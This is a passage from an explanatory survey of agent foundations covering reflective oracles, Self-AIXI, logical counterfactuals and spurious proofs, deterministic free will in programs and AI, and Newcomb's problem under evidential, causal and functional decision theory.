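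An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions. Suppose action A is worth 0.7 and action B 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65, and asks the oracle whether that probability is above one half. The answer is yes, so the agent takes A. If the two values are equal, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle may randomise, as matching pennies requires. The best policy for any environment in the enlarged class is therefore a program with access to the oracle, and a world containing such agents stays within the class.

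No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that a program can approximate one. The program provisionally answers the first question, then the first two, and so on, revising earlier answers whenever it finds an inconsistency. Each answer eventually stops changing, but nobody can tell when it has.

Their agents may still fail if they don't know what game they are playing. In one example, the first player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. Each could win every round by changing its play, but neither does, because its prior leads it to expect any deviation to turn out badly. Thompson sampling solves this problem. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, then picks again. Agents that do this converge to a near-equilibrium in any computable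 game, but they may not cooperate. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplied one. They also explain how their solution avoids earlier proofs that no such class could exist. One of those proofs assumes, roughly, that for every randomising strategy the class contains a deterministic strategy whose every move is one the randomising strategy might well have made. The assumption fails because a strategy with an oracle can choose a different move in round *t* from the *t*-th program on a list of all programs, so every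 deterministic program departs from it at least once.

Another proof adds tiny random amounts to the payoffs. This breaks all exact ties, so rational players stop randomising and fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow such arbitrary changes, and that the oracle influences the agents' beliefs enough to make two values exactly equal. This answers the proof, but the equilibrium then depends on exact ties created by the oracle, and it is unclear what could create them in a noisy physical system.

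### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI plans by searching every possible future, assuming that it will choose perfectly at each later step. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, which instead learns to predict its own behaviour. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies that it might be following, just as AIXI keeps a mixture of environments. At each step it takes the action that would be best if it acted as predicted from then on. Each choice improves slightly on the predicted behaviour, and the agent then learns to predict the improved behaviour.

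Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI under two assumptions. Its actual policy must be among those it considers, and it must meet a technical condition on how far its performance can fall short after actions it would not normally take. They conjecture that it usually meets this condition. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to satisfy the first assumption but do not settle whether the second holds. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes having the agent act at random in a small fraction of steps, which makes it near-optimal in the long run without special assumptions. However, the agent never stops taking random actions, which is dangerous in a world with a heaven and a hell.

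In experiments, a small approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and tied in two. This suggests that self-prediction is a useful technique, but it doesn't test the theorem, which concerns agents that nobody can run. Wyeth and colleagues also suggest, without offering data, that Self-AIXI resembles human planning, since people make plans without knowing whether they will stick to them.

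Self-AIXI still treats its own policy and the environment as independent. Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that instead treats actions and percepts as one sequence generated by a single program. The simplest test is an environment that copies the agent's last action back to it. They show that for some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will be a copy. Such sequences are uncomputable, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce one itself. Rescaling the agent's probabilities so that they always add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment.

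*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines this joint prediction with reflective oracles. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and give more weight to universes with shorter programs. A universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because the description can reuse code. An agent's own choice is therefore evidence about what others will do.

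This changes what the agent does in the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. If it assigns probability *p* to the other player making the same choice as it does, its expected payoff is 2*p* from cooperating and *p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p* from defecting, so it cooperates when *p* is above 3/4. For an exact copy, *p* is 1, so the agent cooperates. It needs only a belief about similarity to do this, whereas FairBot needed its opponent's code.

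Meulemans and colleagues accept that this is evidential reasoning, in which an agent picks the action that would be the best news about the world. Many decision theorists reject it because the choice does not cause the other player's move. The guarantee is also weaker than a Nash equilibrium, because the agents act almost optimally given their own beliefs, which may be wrong about actions they never take. The agents are no easier to build than AIXI with an oracle, although Meulemans and colleagues propose them as a model for today's AI agents, whose underlying networks also predict actions and observations together.

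### When a limit constrains a finite system

The theorems about AIXI are exact, but no physical system can be AIXI. Some of them still apply to real agents because they cover all policies, and every real agent follows a policy. For example, no person or robot can do well in both of Hutter's worlds. Similarly, if only one of a million possible answers earns a reward and wrong answers give no hints, any agent may fail 999,999 times before finding it. No agent can have a higher expected reward than AIXI under the same weights.

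AIXI's success implies nothing about a finite agent unless someone proves how far the finite agent falls short. A proof that predictions eventually converge does not show that they are good after a year. Critch closed a gap of this kind for FairBot by showing that a limited search is enough if it is long enough.

Hutter tried to close this gap for AIXI with a version called AIXI*tl*. By his measure, it does better than any other agent whose program has at most *l* bits and takes at most *t* steps per action, but it needs about *t* × 2ˡ steps per action. For programs of 100 bits, roughly the length of a 12-letter word, a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would need 40,000 years per action even if *t* were 1. At that program length, AIXI*tl* needs about 10³⁰ times as much computing time as the agents it surpasses, so the theorem doesn't show that anyone should build it.

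Like AIXI, AIXI*tl* cannot simulate its equal. It chooses among programs that act within *t* steps, and none of them has time to run a second AIXI*tl*. Agents with finite computing power therefore also have difficulty modelling each other. People do too, and since their brains are finite, their reasoning about each other's reasoning has to stop somewhere. Wyeth and colleagues regard a reflective oracle as one possible model of how it stops, but they find it hard to justify the assumption that all players share an oracle. They speculate that the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

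## How a deterministic program can choose, and whether this settles free will

Unlike AIXI, a program that is part of the world it acts on needs an account of what it could do, since only one action will happen. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that free will here takes "an acute but concrete form". An intelligent program has to show that it has alternatives without denying that it is a deterministic machine.

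### What an automaton "can" do

McCarthy and Hayes picture the world as a network of automata, simple machines that send each other signals. An automaton's present state and the signals it receives determine its next state, and its state determines the signals it sends. To find out what one automaton can do, we replace its outgoing signals with ones we choose. The automaton can bring about a condition if some sequence of these signals would eventually produce it, whether or not the automaton would actually have sent them.

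In one of their examples, three automata all start in state 0. At each step, the second adds to its state whatever the first sends, plus twice whatever the third sends. The first sends 2 at the opening step and 1 at every step after that, while the third always sends 0. The second therefore goes from 0 to 2, then keeps rising by 1, and is never in state 1. By the definition, the first automaton *can* put the second in state 1, because sending 1 at the opening step would do it. The third cannot, because the second will reach at least 2 at that step whether the third sends 0 or 1. So there is a fact about which parts of the system could have produced an event, even if the event never happens.

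While a program is reasoning about what to do, it has not yet computed its output, so McCarthy and Hayes think it should use this sense of "can". The same method gives definite answers to questions like "would the match have lit if I had struck it?", and a program needs such answers to learn from its mistakes.

What a person can do depends on where we cut. If we cut at the person's joints, they can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would achieve it. If we cut where nerve signals reach the muscles, they cannot do that, but they can ride a unicycle without having learnt. If we cut at an imagined "organ of will", which sends decisions to the rest of the brain, they cannot dial the President's secret telephone number because they don't know it. With the narrowest cut, people could do only what they actually do, and the word "can" would be superfluous. McCarthy and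 Hayes conclude that several senses are useful and none is best.

The answers also depend on how we divide the world into parts. A Martian might group all the heads in a room into one automaton and all the bodies into another. McCarthy and Hayes reply that a head interacts far more with its own body than with other heads. They also use a counting argument to show that few systems can be split into parts that exchange only a few signals, so a system that can be split this way probably can't be split this way along different lines.

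This is more reassuring about people in a room than about software, which can run in several places at once. Suppose two identical deterministic programs play the prisoner's dilemma. If we cut the first program's output, we find that it "can" defect while the second cooperates, even though identical programs with identical inputs always make the same move.

### McCarthy's two-part chooser

McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, later asked what a deterministic system must do in order to choose. He divides the mechanism into two parts. The first works out the available actions and the consequences of each. The second picks the action with the preferred consequences and carries it out. If Result(*a*, *s*) is the situation that follows when the actor takes action *a* in situation *s*, his two formulas are, lightly simplified:

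- Occurs(Does(*actor*, Choose(*actor*, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*)), *s*)
- Choose(*actor*, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if the actor prefers Result(*a*₁, *s*) to Result(*a*₂, *s*), and *a*₂ otherwise

The first formula means that the actor does whatever it chooses, and the second defines the choice. The theory of results is nondeterministic because it gives a future for each action without specifying which action will happen. The second formula determines which action that is, so a deterministic process is using a nondeterministic theory as a tool for calculation.

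McCarthy's example is greedy John, who prefers more wealth to less and has two possible actions. One would leave him with $2 million and the other with $1 million. The formulas imply that John takes the first action. McCarthy thinks this may be about the simplest possible case of free will, and he disagrees with Dennett, who held that free will requires a complex system. John compares rough sketches of the two future worlds and doesn't have to imagine either one completely. McCarthy regards finding the right kind of sketch as part of the problem of building human-level AI.

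A typical program for noughts and crosses compares possible moves. Another program could play identically by looking up the right move for every position in a table. Only the first would have free will in McCarthy's sense, because his criterion concerns internal structure. As with the two thermostats earlier, nobody could tell the programs apart by their behaviour. Ken Thompson built tables for chess endgames with up to five pieces, but a table for the whole game would be far too large. McCarthy therefore conjectured that any successful chess program must compare consequences. If he is right, good play in a large enough game is evidence that a program does so.

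McCarthy claimed that almost no animal behaviour meets his criterion. A frog that sees a fly and flicks out its tongue is reacting directly, and so is an animal that blinks to protect its eye. An animal that weighed the danger to its eyes before pushing through a bush would be choosing. Much human action also fails the test, because practice replaces comparison with automatic reaction. McCarthy called his view of frogs a "prejudice". He would accept that frogs choose if seeing a fly weakly activated the brain area that responds to its taste, and if a frog facing two flies activated this area for each in turn, then chose consistently according to taste.

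McCarthy also proposed an experiment with apes. The ape moves a lever left or right, which pushes a prize off one side of a shelf. The prize hits a baffle, which deflects it either to the ape or to a rival. The ape can see the whole apparatus, so it could work out where the prize will go. But with a single baffle, it might just learn which way to move the lever for each setting. He therefore suggested six baffles with two settings each, which makes 64 combinations. The ape would train on 32 of them and then be tested on the other 32.

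An ape that guessed would get all 32 new cases right about once in four billion attempts. Memorising the training cases would not help, because the new ones aren't among them. But the ape might find a shortcut. If the last baffle alone determined where the prize landed, for example, the ape could ignore the other five. The experimenter would have to build the apparatus so that no simple cue predicts the result.

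McCarthy leaves out praise and blame, and he doesn't require a system to know that it has choices. Readers who object on philosophical grounds to calling this real free will may call it imitation free will. He agrees with Locke and Hume that free will is compatible with determinism, but his formulas don't support that view, because they describe a mechanism that selects by comparing options, which a sceptic can also accept.

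### Programs that reason about their own output

McCarthy supplied the facts about what would follow from each of John's actions. In *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, Slepnev (2010) wanted a program to derive such facts itself, given complete information about the world and its own code. He imagines two programs, *world* and *agent*. *World* runs *agent* and returns a payoff, and *agent* can read the code of both.

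Suppose *world* pays $5 if *agent* outputs 5 and $10 if it outputs 10. *Agent* searches, up to some maximum length, for proofs of statements of the form "if *agent* outputs *A*, *world* pays *U*". When the search ends, it outputs the *A* paired with the largest *U*. It quickly proves that 5 leads to $5 and 10 leads to $10, so it outputs 10.

The first of these statements has a false premise, because *agent* does not output 5. In standard logic, any "if … then" statement with a false premise is true, so it is equally true that if *agent* outputs 5, *world* pays a million dollars. But *agent* can't prove this as long as its axioms prove only true statements. If it did, it would output 5 to get the million, *world* would pay only $5, and the statement would be false. *Agent* cannot use this argument to discover what it will do, because the argument relies on the consistency of *agent*'s axioms,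 which the axioms themselves cannot prove.

Slepnev concluded that a program can know itself perfectly and still weigh its options without contradiction, and he called the result "a workable concept of 'could'". *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) explains how *agent* can be said to control *world*, even though *world* takes no input and its code already fixes its output. *Agent* usually can't compute that output in advance, but by deciding, it can make statements about its own decision true, along with whatever follows from them.

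This handles the case of the two identical programs. If *world* contains a second program that provably gives the same output as *agent*, then whatever *agent* proves about its own output also applies to the other program's output, even if their source code differs. Nobody has to cut causal links or specify where *agent* appears in *world*.

A commenter on Slepnev's post asked what the method adds over replacing *agent* with each possible output and running *world*. Slepnev answered "Admittedly, not much", apart from detecting disguised copies of *agent*. He had wanted to show that an agent with self-knowledge can still think about alternatives.

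Another commenter pointed out that the argument guarantees that the agent is right about the action it takes, but not about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose *world* pays $1,000 for action 1 and $5 for action 2, and that the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. It is 99% sure that "if I take action 1, I get $1" and equally sure that "if I take action 2, I get $5". So it takes action 2 and gets $5, which is $995 less than action 1 would have paid. Yet both statements are true, the first because its premise is false.

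### The choice between $5 and $10

Proofs can fail in the same way if an agent uses them differently. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, the world again pays whatever amount the agent outputs. This agent tries to prove statements of the form "if I output 5, I get *x*, and if I output 10, I get *y*". It outputs 5 if it finds a proof of one in which *x* is larger than *y*, and 10 otherwise. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, although one would expect it to find none and collect $10.

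Let *P* be the statement "if the agent outputs 5, it gets $5, and if it outputs 10, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose *P* has a proof. The agent finds it and outputs 5, because $5 is more than nothing.
2. The agent gets $5, so the first half of *P* is true.
3. The agent does not output 10, so the second half has a false premise and is also true.
4. So if *P* has a proof, *P* is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this from the code.
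5. By Löb's theorem, which also explains why two FairBots cooperate, *P* has a proof.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because of a statement that is true only because the agent rejects the $10. More thinking doesn't correct the mistake, and experience can't, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what happens.

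They admit that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent outputs 5 when it finds a proof and 10 when it doesn't. A fairer example would use an agent that looks for any proofs about its payoffs, starting with the shortest, and takes the better action. It would choose correctly here, because the genuine proofs are very short. But if someone replaced the world with an equivalent one that was harder to analyse, the genuine proofs would get longer and the spurious ones would not, so the agent might find a spurious proof first. Slepnev's agent finishes its search before acting, so it avoids this error as long as the genuine proof about the best action is short enough to find.

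No real machine can be sure that its hardware will work, but this uncertainty does not solve the problem. An agent that is certain to take the $10 cannot calculate the expected payoff given that it takes the $5, because the calculation divides by the probability of taking the $5, which is zero. A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the result can be misleading. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may then expect going right to end badly because it would be malfunctioning, whatever the right-hand path is like.

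An agent could also force itself to try each action now and then, at moments it can't predict. But its experience would then only teach it about actions taken at random. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. A single random theft might go unpunished, since the interviewer could not have predicted it. If the agent concluded that stealing is profitable and began to steal regularly, the interviewer would see this in the code and hire someone else.

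Commenters on Nesov's post discuss a "chicken rule", under which an agent immediately takes any action it has proved it will not take. If the agent's axioms are sound, it never finds such a proof, because taking the action would make the proved statement false. The agent therefore cannot prove that any of its options is impossible, but it may still assign the wrong consequences to them.

Simple programs cause a different difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and recommends the first policy that provably leads to one. An agent that uses it to choose its own policy finds the best policy with a provable outcome. But suppose we apply it to a program that always outputs "Low", when High, Medium and Low would score 3, 2 and 1. The procedure can easily prove that the program never outputs "Medium". From this it can prove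 that if the program outputs "Medium", it gets 3, so it may recommend Medium, although High would score more. Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex a program must be before we call it an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count.

These procedures all need a theory of logical counterfactuals, which are statements of what would follow if a fixed program gave an output that it does not give. Supposing that a program gave a different output contradicts mathematics, because its output follows from its code, whereas supposing that someone had struck a match changes one event without contradicting logic. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail if the program's output were different, and how this would affect the outputs of other programs. They say it is not clear that these questions even have meaningful answers, and *Embedded Agency* also lists the problem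 as open.

The traditional puzzle is how anyone could have acted otherwise, given the past and the laws of nature. Theorists who replaced the person with a program to avoid this puzzle have met it again, with the laws of logic in place of the laws of nature. Yet people easily choose $10 over $5. According to Demski and Garrabrant, a person who tried to imagine taking the $5 might think "I'd have to be blind!", but would still see that taking it was worse. They infer that human decision-making involves something we do not yet understand.

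### Does decision theory assume free will?

Slepnev told his commenters that he would rather not discuss free will. List (2024) argues in *Decision theory presupposes free will* that decision theorists have to assume it. For List, free will requires intentional agency (acting on beliefs and goals), alternative possibilities to choose from, and causal control (the agent's mental states make the difference to what it does). Decision theorists draw a tree of possible choices and pick out one path as rational. If that path were the only possible one, calling it rational would add nothing, and if only some other path were possible, decision theorists would be advising people to do what they can't.

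List makes a similar argument about predicting behaviour. Economists record which option a person takes from each menu, for example an apple from a menu of apples, bananas and coconuts. If the person could only ever have taken the apple, it is unclear what the menu is. It could be the fruits the person falsely believes they could take, but economists would then have to know people's beliefs before they could observe their choices. It could be the fruits the economist falsely believes the person could take, but the theory would then be about the economist's mistakes. Or it could be whatever other people would take in the same situation, but List thinks this is circular, because being in the same situation means having the same options.

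The definition by McCarthy and Hayes suggests another answer. A banana is an option for a person if some output of their brain would put it in their hand. An experimenter can check this by looking at the table, nobody has to believe anything false, and it can be true of a fully deterministic system. List thinks free choice requires more than one future to be really possible. But this weaker sense of "possible" seems to be enough for recording choices and for comparing the payoffs of taking or leaving an umbrella. List's argument therefore shows that decision theory needs options, but not that it needs an open future.

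*Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) presents List's own way of reconciling forks with determinism. A complete physical description of a system may allow only one future. A description in terms of beliefs and goals is coarser, so it fits many physical states, which may lead to different actions. Several futures are therefore possible at the level of agents.

List's argument works better for people than for idealised agents. He says that a person who prefers soft drinks could still order wine, although it would be irrational. Greedy John could not act irrationally, because his axioms require him always to act on his preference. His description therefore allows only one action, even at the level of beliefs and goals.

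List argues that free will is real by comparing it to gravity. Scientists believe in gravity because their best explanations require it, and the best explanations of voting, shopping and religious practice require people who choose between options. Sceptics reply that such explanations may be useful fictions. List quotes the biologist Jerry Coyne, who calls the brain a "computer made of meat" that must obey the laws of physics, and the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who considers free will an illusion, but one that is essential for rational decisions. List answers that universities and economies don't appear in physics either, and nobody concludes that they are unreal. He thinks anyone who believes in gravity because it explains things should, to be consistent, believe in choice for the same reason.

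The comparison with gravity doesn't help with programs like FairBot, because mathematicians can prove from the code what these programs will do without assuming that the programs have options. The programmers have the options, since the definition of program equilibrium assumes that they could have submitted different programs.

#### Free will in AI systems

List applies the same three conditions to AI. He asks whether the best explanation of a system treats it as an agent with options and control over its actions. To test for control, he asks whether the system would act the same way in similar circumstances if it had a certain goal, and whether it would have acted differently without that goal. He does not require unpredictable behaviour, random algorithms or consciousness. He thinks moral responsibility takes more than free will.

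McCarthy says that chess programs have free will because they compare the consequences of moves. List disagrees, because we can explain a chess computer equally well by treating it as a rule that turns each position into the next. He says the same of thermostats. But Dennett points out that even the designers of the best chess computers could not predict them in this way, so List's simpler explanation may exist only in principle. List himself notes that if we need the program's goal to write down the rule, we may not have eliminated choice from the explanation.

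List's test also has the odd consequence that better tools for analysing programs could weaken the case for a system's free will even if the system stayed the same. He can reply that he treats the need for such explanations as evidence of free will, not as its definition, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

The computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum set a much higher standard in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (2022). As List reports, they define free will as "the ability to violate physics", which no deterministic machine has. They add that such a machine can still "rightly and firmly" believe that it is free. They also define the *exercise* of free will as choosing between two or more options, which any animal or machine with the right kind of architecture can do. A machine that chooses therefore exercises free will by the second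 definition, even though its belief that it is free, however reasonable, is false by the first.

List would object that the first definition also denies free will to every human being. When judges distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker, they don't ask whether the criminal broke the laws of physics. This is a good reason not to use the Blums' definition in court, but it doesn't refute them, because they can agree that the distinction is useful and deny that it concerns free will.

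In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) goes further than List and argues that some agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to act already have "functional free will". He uses List's three conditions and Dennett's intentional stance. According to Mindplex's *AI agents show signs of free will*, he examines Voyager, which plays the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional drone with abilities like those of modern military drones. Because Spitenik is fictional, it can illustrate what the conditions require but can't show that any actual machine meets them.

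Martela told The Debrief that "we need to assume they have free will" to understand these agents and predict their behaviour. This claim is partly empirical, and one could test it by comparing predictions based on Voyager's goals with predictions from a model without goals or options. If the second did just as well, List's criterion would count against Martela. List also objects to the word "functional" because it suggests a lesser kind of free will. In his view there is only one kind, and it exists at the level of agents, not at the level of physics.

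### Can an agent predict its own choice?

Gilboa raises a further objection that closely resembles the $5 and $10 problem. In the passage List quotes, he says a rational person must consider different possible choices and also notice regularities in their own behaviour. Gilboa knows that he prefers not to jump out of the window. To deliberate about jumping, he would have to treat it as possible while knowing that it isn't.

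List replies that a predictable choice is still a choice. He doesn't drink alcohol, so his friends can predict what he will order, but he could still order wine. His preferences explain his order without making it inevitable, whereas the laws of nature that astronomers use to predict eclipses leave no alternative. This is a good answer for people who know their own habits, but not for a program that can prove its output from its code, because that proof, like the astronomers' calculation, leaves no alternative.

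The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argue that a deliberating agent cannot assign probabilities to its own options. *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) sets out two of their arguments. The first concerns betting, which many theorists use to measure probabilities. If someone will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, we infer that they give rain a probability of 30%. But a diner choosing between red and white wine might pay $90 for a ticket that pays $100 if they choose red, then order red just to collect. The price they will pay depends on how much they like each wine and how much they stand to gain from the bet, so it does not measure how likely they thought they were to choose red. The second is that probabilities for one's own options are useless, because the agent needs to know only how good each option is.

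Rabinowicz was not convinced by these arguments and doubted that the thesis would matter much to theories of rational choice even if it were true. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defended the thesis on both points. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues that a diner who is still deciding can have probabilities for red and white, and suggests several theoretical uses for them. The betting argument seems to show less than Levi and Spohn want. Even if offering a bet changes the diner's probabilities, the diner may still have had some beforehand, just as water has a temperature before a thermometer heats it.

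In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Katia Vavova replies that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis and the best argument for it, and so misses a deep puzzle that every agent faces. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price argue that the thesis has a valid core and that some of the disputes come from differences in terminology.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (Askell, 2019) considers the related claim that others cannot always predict the action of an agent that is free to choose, even if they know everything about the agent and it never decides at random. But prediction can also fail for an agent that nobody would call free, such as a two-line program that reads a prediction of its output and then outputs something else. Anyone with the code can work out how the program will respond to each prediction, but nobody can show it a correct one, because the prediction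 is one of its inputs. This kind of unpredictability is therefore not evidence of free will.

Agent programs can also be used to test the thesis about probabilities. Self-AIXI assigns probabilities to its own next action while choosing it. This causes no contradiction, and the agent can still come to perform as well as AIXI, so having such probabilities is compatible with choosing well, contrary to the strongest form of the thesis. But Levi and Spohn are right that the agent does not use the probability of its present action to choose it. Self-AIXI uses its predictions of later actions to evaluate its present options, then takes the best one.

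## Newcomb's problem for programs and for people

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969, is how an agent should choose when somebody has already predicted its choice and acted on the prediction. Anyone who has a program's code may be able to predict its choices, and if the predictor can copy the program, it is easy to work out which code earns the most. Philosophers still disagree about what a person should choose, so the problem is a good test of whether results about programs apply to people.

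A participant faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1 million or nothing. The participant may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Beforehand, a predictor examined the participant and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the participant to one-box. Nobody can change the contents now. The participant knows all this and how often the predictor is right.

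### Three decision theories

In evidential decision theory, the best action is the one with the highest expected utility given that the agent takes it. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *R* about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. The expected payoff is then *R* × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 + (1 − *R*) × $1,000,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing is better by this standard whenever *R* is above 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. At 90% accuracy, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

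According to causal decision theory, an agent should take the action with the best effects. By the time the participant chooses, the million is either in the box or not. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. So under this theory the participant should take both boxes, however accurate the predictor is.

The causal answer is more popular in a medical example. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Not smoking would be good news about one's health but would not improve it, so somebody who enjoys smoking might as well smoke. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, knows of nobody who disagrees. Defenders of evidential decision theory usually reach the same answer by arguing that smokers can already feel the craving, so they learn nothing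 more about the lesion by giving in to it.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a third theory, in which an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. According to MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), this means counting the effects across all instances of the agent's algorithm. If the predictor computes the same function as the participant, the output determines both the prediction and the choice, so the theory recommends taking one box. The lesion doesn't compute anybody's decision, so the theory also recommends smoking. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the link between two implementations of one function, which give the same result for logical reasons even if neither causes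 the other.

### The problem as a program

Newcomb's problem is easy to write as a program if the predictor is perfect. Let *policy* be the player's deterministic program, which returns either "one" or "two". The program for the whole situation goes as follows:

1. Put $1,000 in the transparent box.
2. Run *policy* and store the result as the prediction.
3. If the prediction is "one", put $1 million in the opaque box. Otherwise leave it empty.
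4. Run *policy* again and store the result as the choice.
5. Pay out the opaque box if the choice is "one", and both boxes if it is "two".

If *policy* always returns "one", step 2 predicts one-boxing, step 3 fills the opaque box, step 4 chooses only that box, and the player gets $1,000,000. If *policy* always returns "two", step 3 leaves the opaque box empty and the player gets $1,000. A deterministic policy returns the same result in steps 2 and 4, so the player can't end up with $1,001,000 or with nothing. The one-boxing policy is therefore the better one to put into this program. The prisoner's dilemma between exact copies has the same structure, with *policy* supplying both players' moves.

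In this picture, causal decision theory adds a line after step 4 that overwrites the choice with a value from outside the program. If *policy* returns "one", the opaque box is already full, and overwriting the choice with "two" raises the payout to $1,001,000. If *policy* returns "two", the box is empty, and overwriting the choice with "one" lowers the payout from $1,000 to nothing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more either way. This reasoning is correct if something really can change the choice from outside, such as a cosmic ray that flips a bit during step 4 and that the predictor could not have foreseen. But in the program as written, the choice comes from the same code as the prediction. McCarthy and Hayes used the same kind of overwriting to define what an automaton "can" do.

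Yudkowsky and Soares likewise accuse causal decision theorists of imagining that an agent's action changes while its decision function stays the same. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies this. When he asks what would happen if a two-boxer took one box, he imagines a person whose decision function outputs "one", with the contents of the box unchanged. This makes sense for a person facing a fallible predictor, because the prediction might have been wrong. In the program, the same scenario would require step 4 to return something different from step 2, which is impossible.

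Tracing the program does not refute causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist who wrote *policy* before step 2 would also make it a one-boxer, because the code causes the prediction. The dispute is about what someone should choose if they start deciding after the opaque box has been filled or left empty. The program also assumes that the predictor runs *policy*. If step 2 instead looked up the player's birthplace in a table, a one-boxer and a two-boxer from the same town would find the same amount in the opaque box, and the two-boxer would leave with $1,000 more.

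### Predicting people from statistics

Neal, a statistician, thinks the debate has gone on so long because philosophers rarely say how the predictor works. His first predictor uses ordinary statistics. It might record whether people were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 centimetres tall and have a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. These four yes-or-no facts give 16 categories, and the predictor needs data on how often people in each category take one box.

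In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor always guesses the more common choice in each category, it correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can make these rates equal by also guessing "one box" for a random 14% of the first category, which makes it correct for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. By the evidential calculation, one-boxing is then worth $770,000 and two-boxing $231,000.

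To collect the data, the experimenters would have to convince early participants that the predictor was already accurate, watch what they chose, and adjust the claimed accuracy until it became true. Neal thinks this would be expensive and unethical but possible today. He also discusses a 1992 experiment in which Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that a program from MIT had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. About 65% took one box. The program didn't exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have predicted about 70% of the choices from those answers. That figure is probably too high, because they tested the rule on the same people they used to find it. The stakes were also only about a dollar. Still, the result suggests that one can predict people's choices in this problem without simulating their thoughts.

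The participants must not know both their own category and the predictor's rule for it. If they did, they could work out the chance that the opaque box is full before they chose. Their choice would then provide no further evidence about its contents, and even evidential decision theory would recommend taking both boxes.

Neal argues that people facing a statistical predictor should take both boxes. He starts with a simpler case in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everybody. Participants know that either 80% or 20% of the population would take one box, but not which. The predictor fills everyone's opaque box if one-boxers are the majority, and nobody's otherwise. A participant who has no other information and seems typical can take their own choice as evidence of what the majority does, so evidential decision theory values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000.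 Yet whichever group is the majority, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so this case doesn't support the one-boxers' usual argument that two-boxing can't be rational because it leaves people poorer.

When the predictor makes a separate prediction for each person, most one-boxers end up richer, so Neal needs a further argument. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor is right 80% of the time. The predictor might be using church membership, library loans or bowling scores, and the participants don't know which. Neal says that a participant who knew exactly what linked their choice to the prediction should take both boxes, just as the smoker should smoke. Since this holds whatever the links are, he concludes that it also holds for a participant who doesn't know them.

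The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, rejects this last step. Before participants learn about the links, their choice is evidence about the box, and afterwards it isn't. Ahmed thinks these are different problems, and that treating the difference as irrelevant already assumes that evidential decision theory is wrong. Neal answers with a version of the smoking example in which the lesion affects which decision theory people use. Evidential decision theory seems to recommend paying to find out whether one has the lesion and then smoking whatever the result, which Neal thinks is clearly irrational. Ahmed considers this version impossible. The simpler case is harder to dismiss, because it shows that an action can be strong evidence of a good outcome and still leave everyone who takes it $1,000 poorer than their neighbours.

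### Predicting people by simulating them

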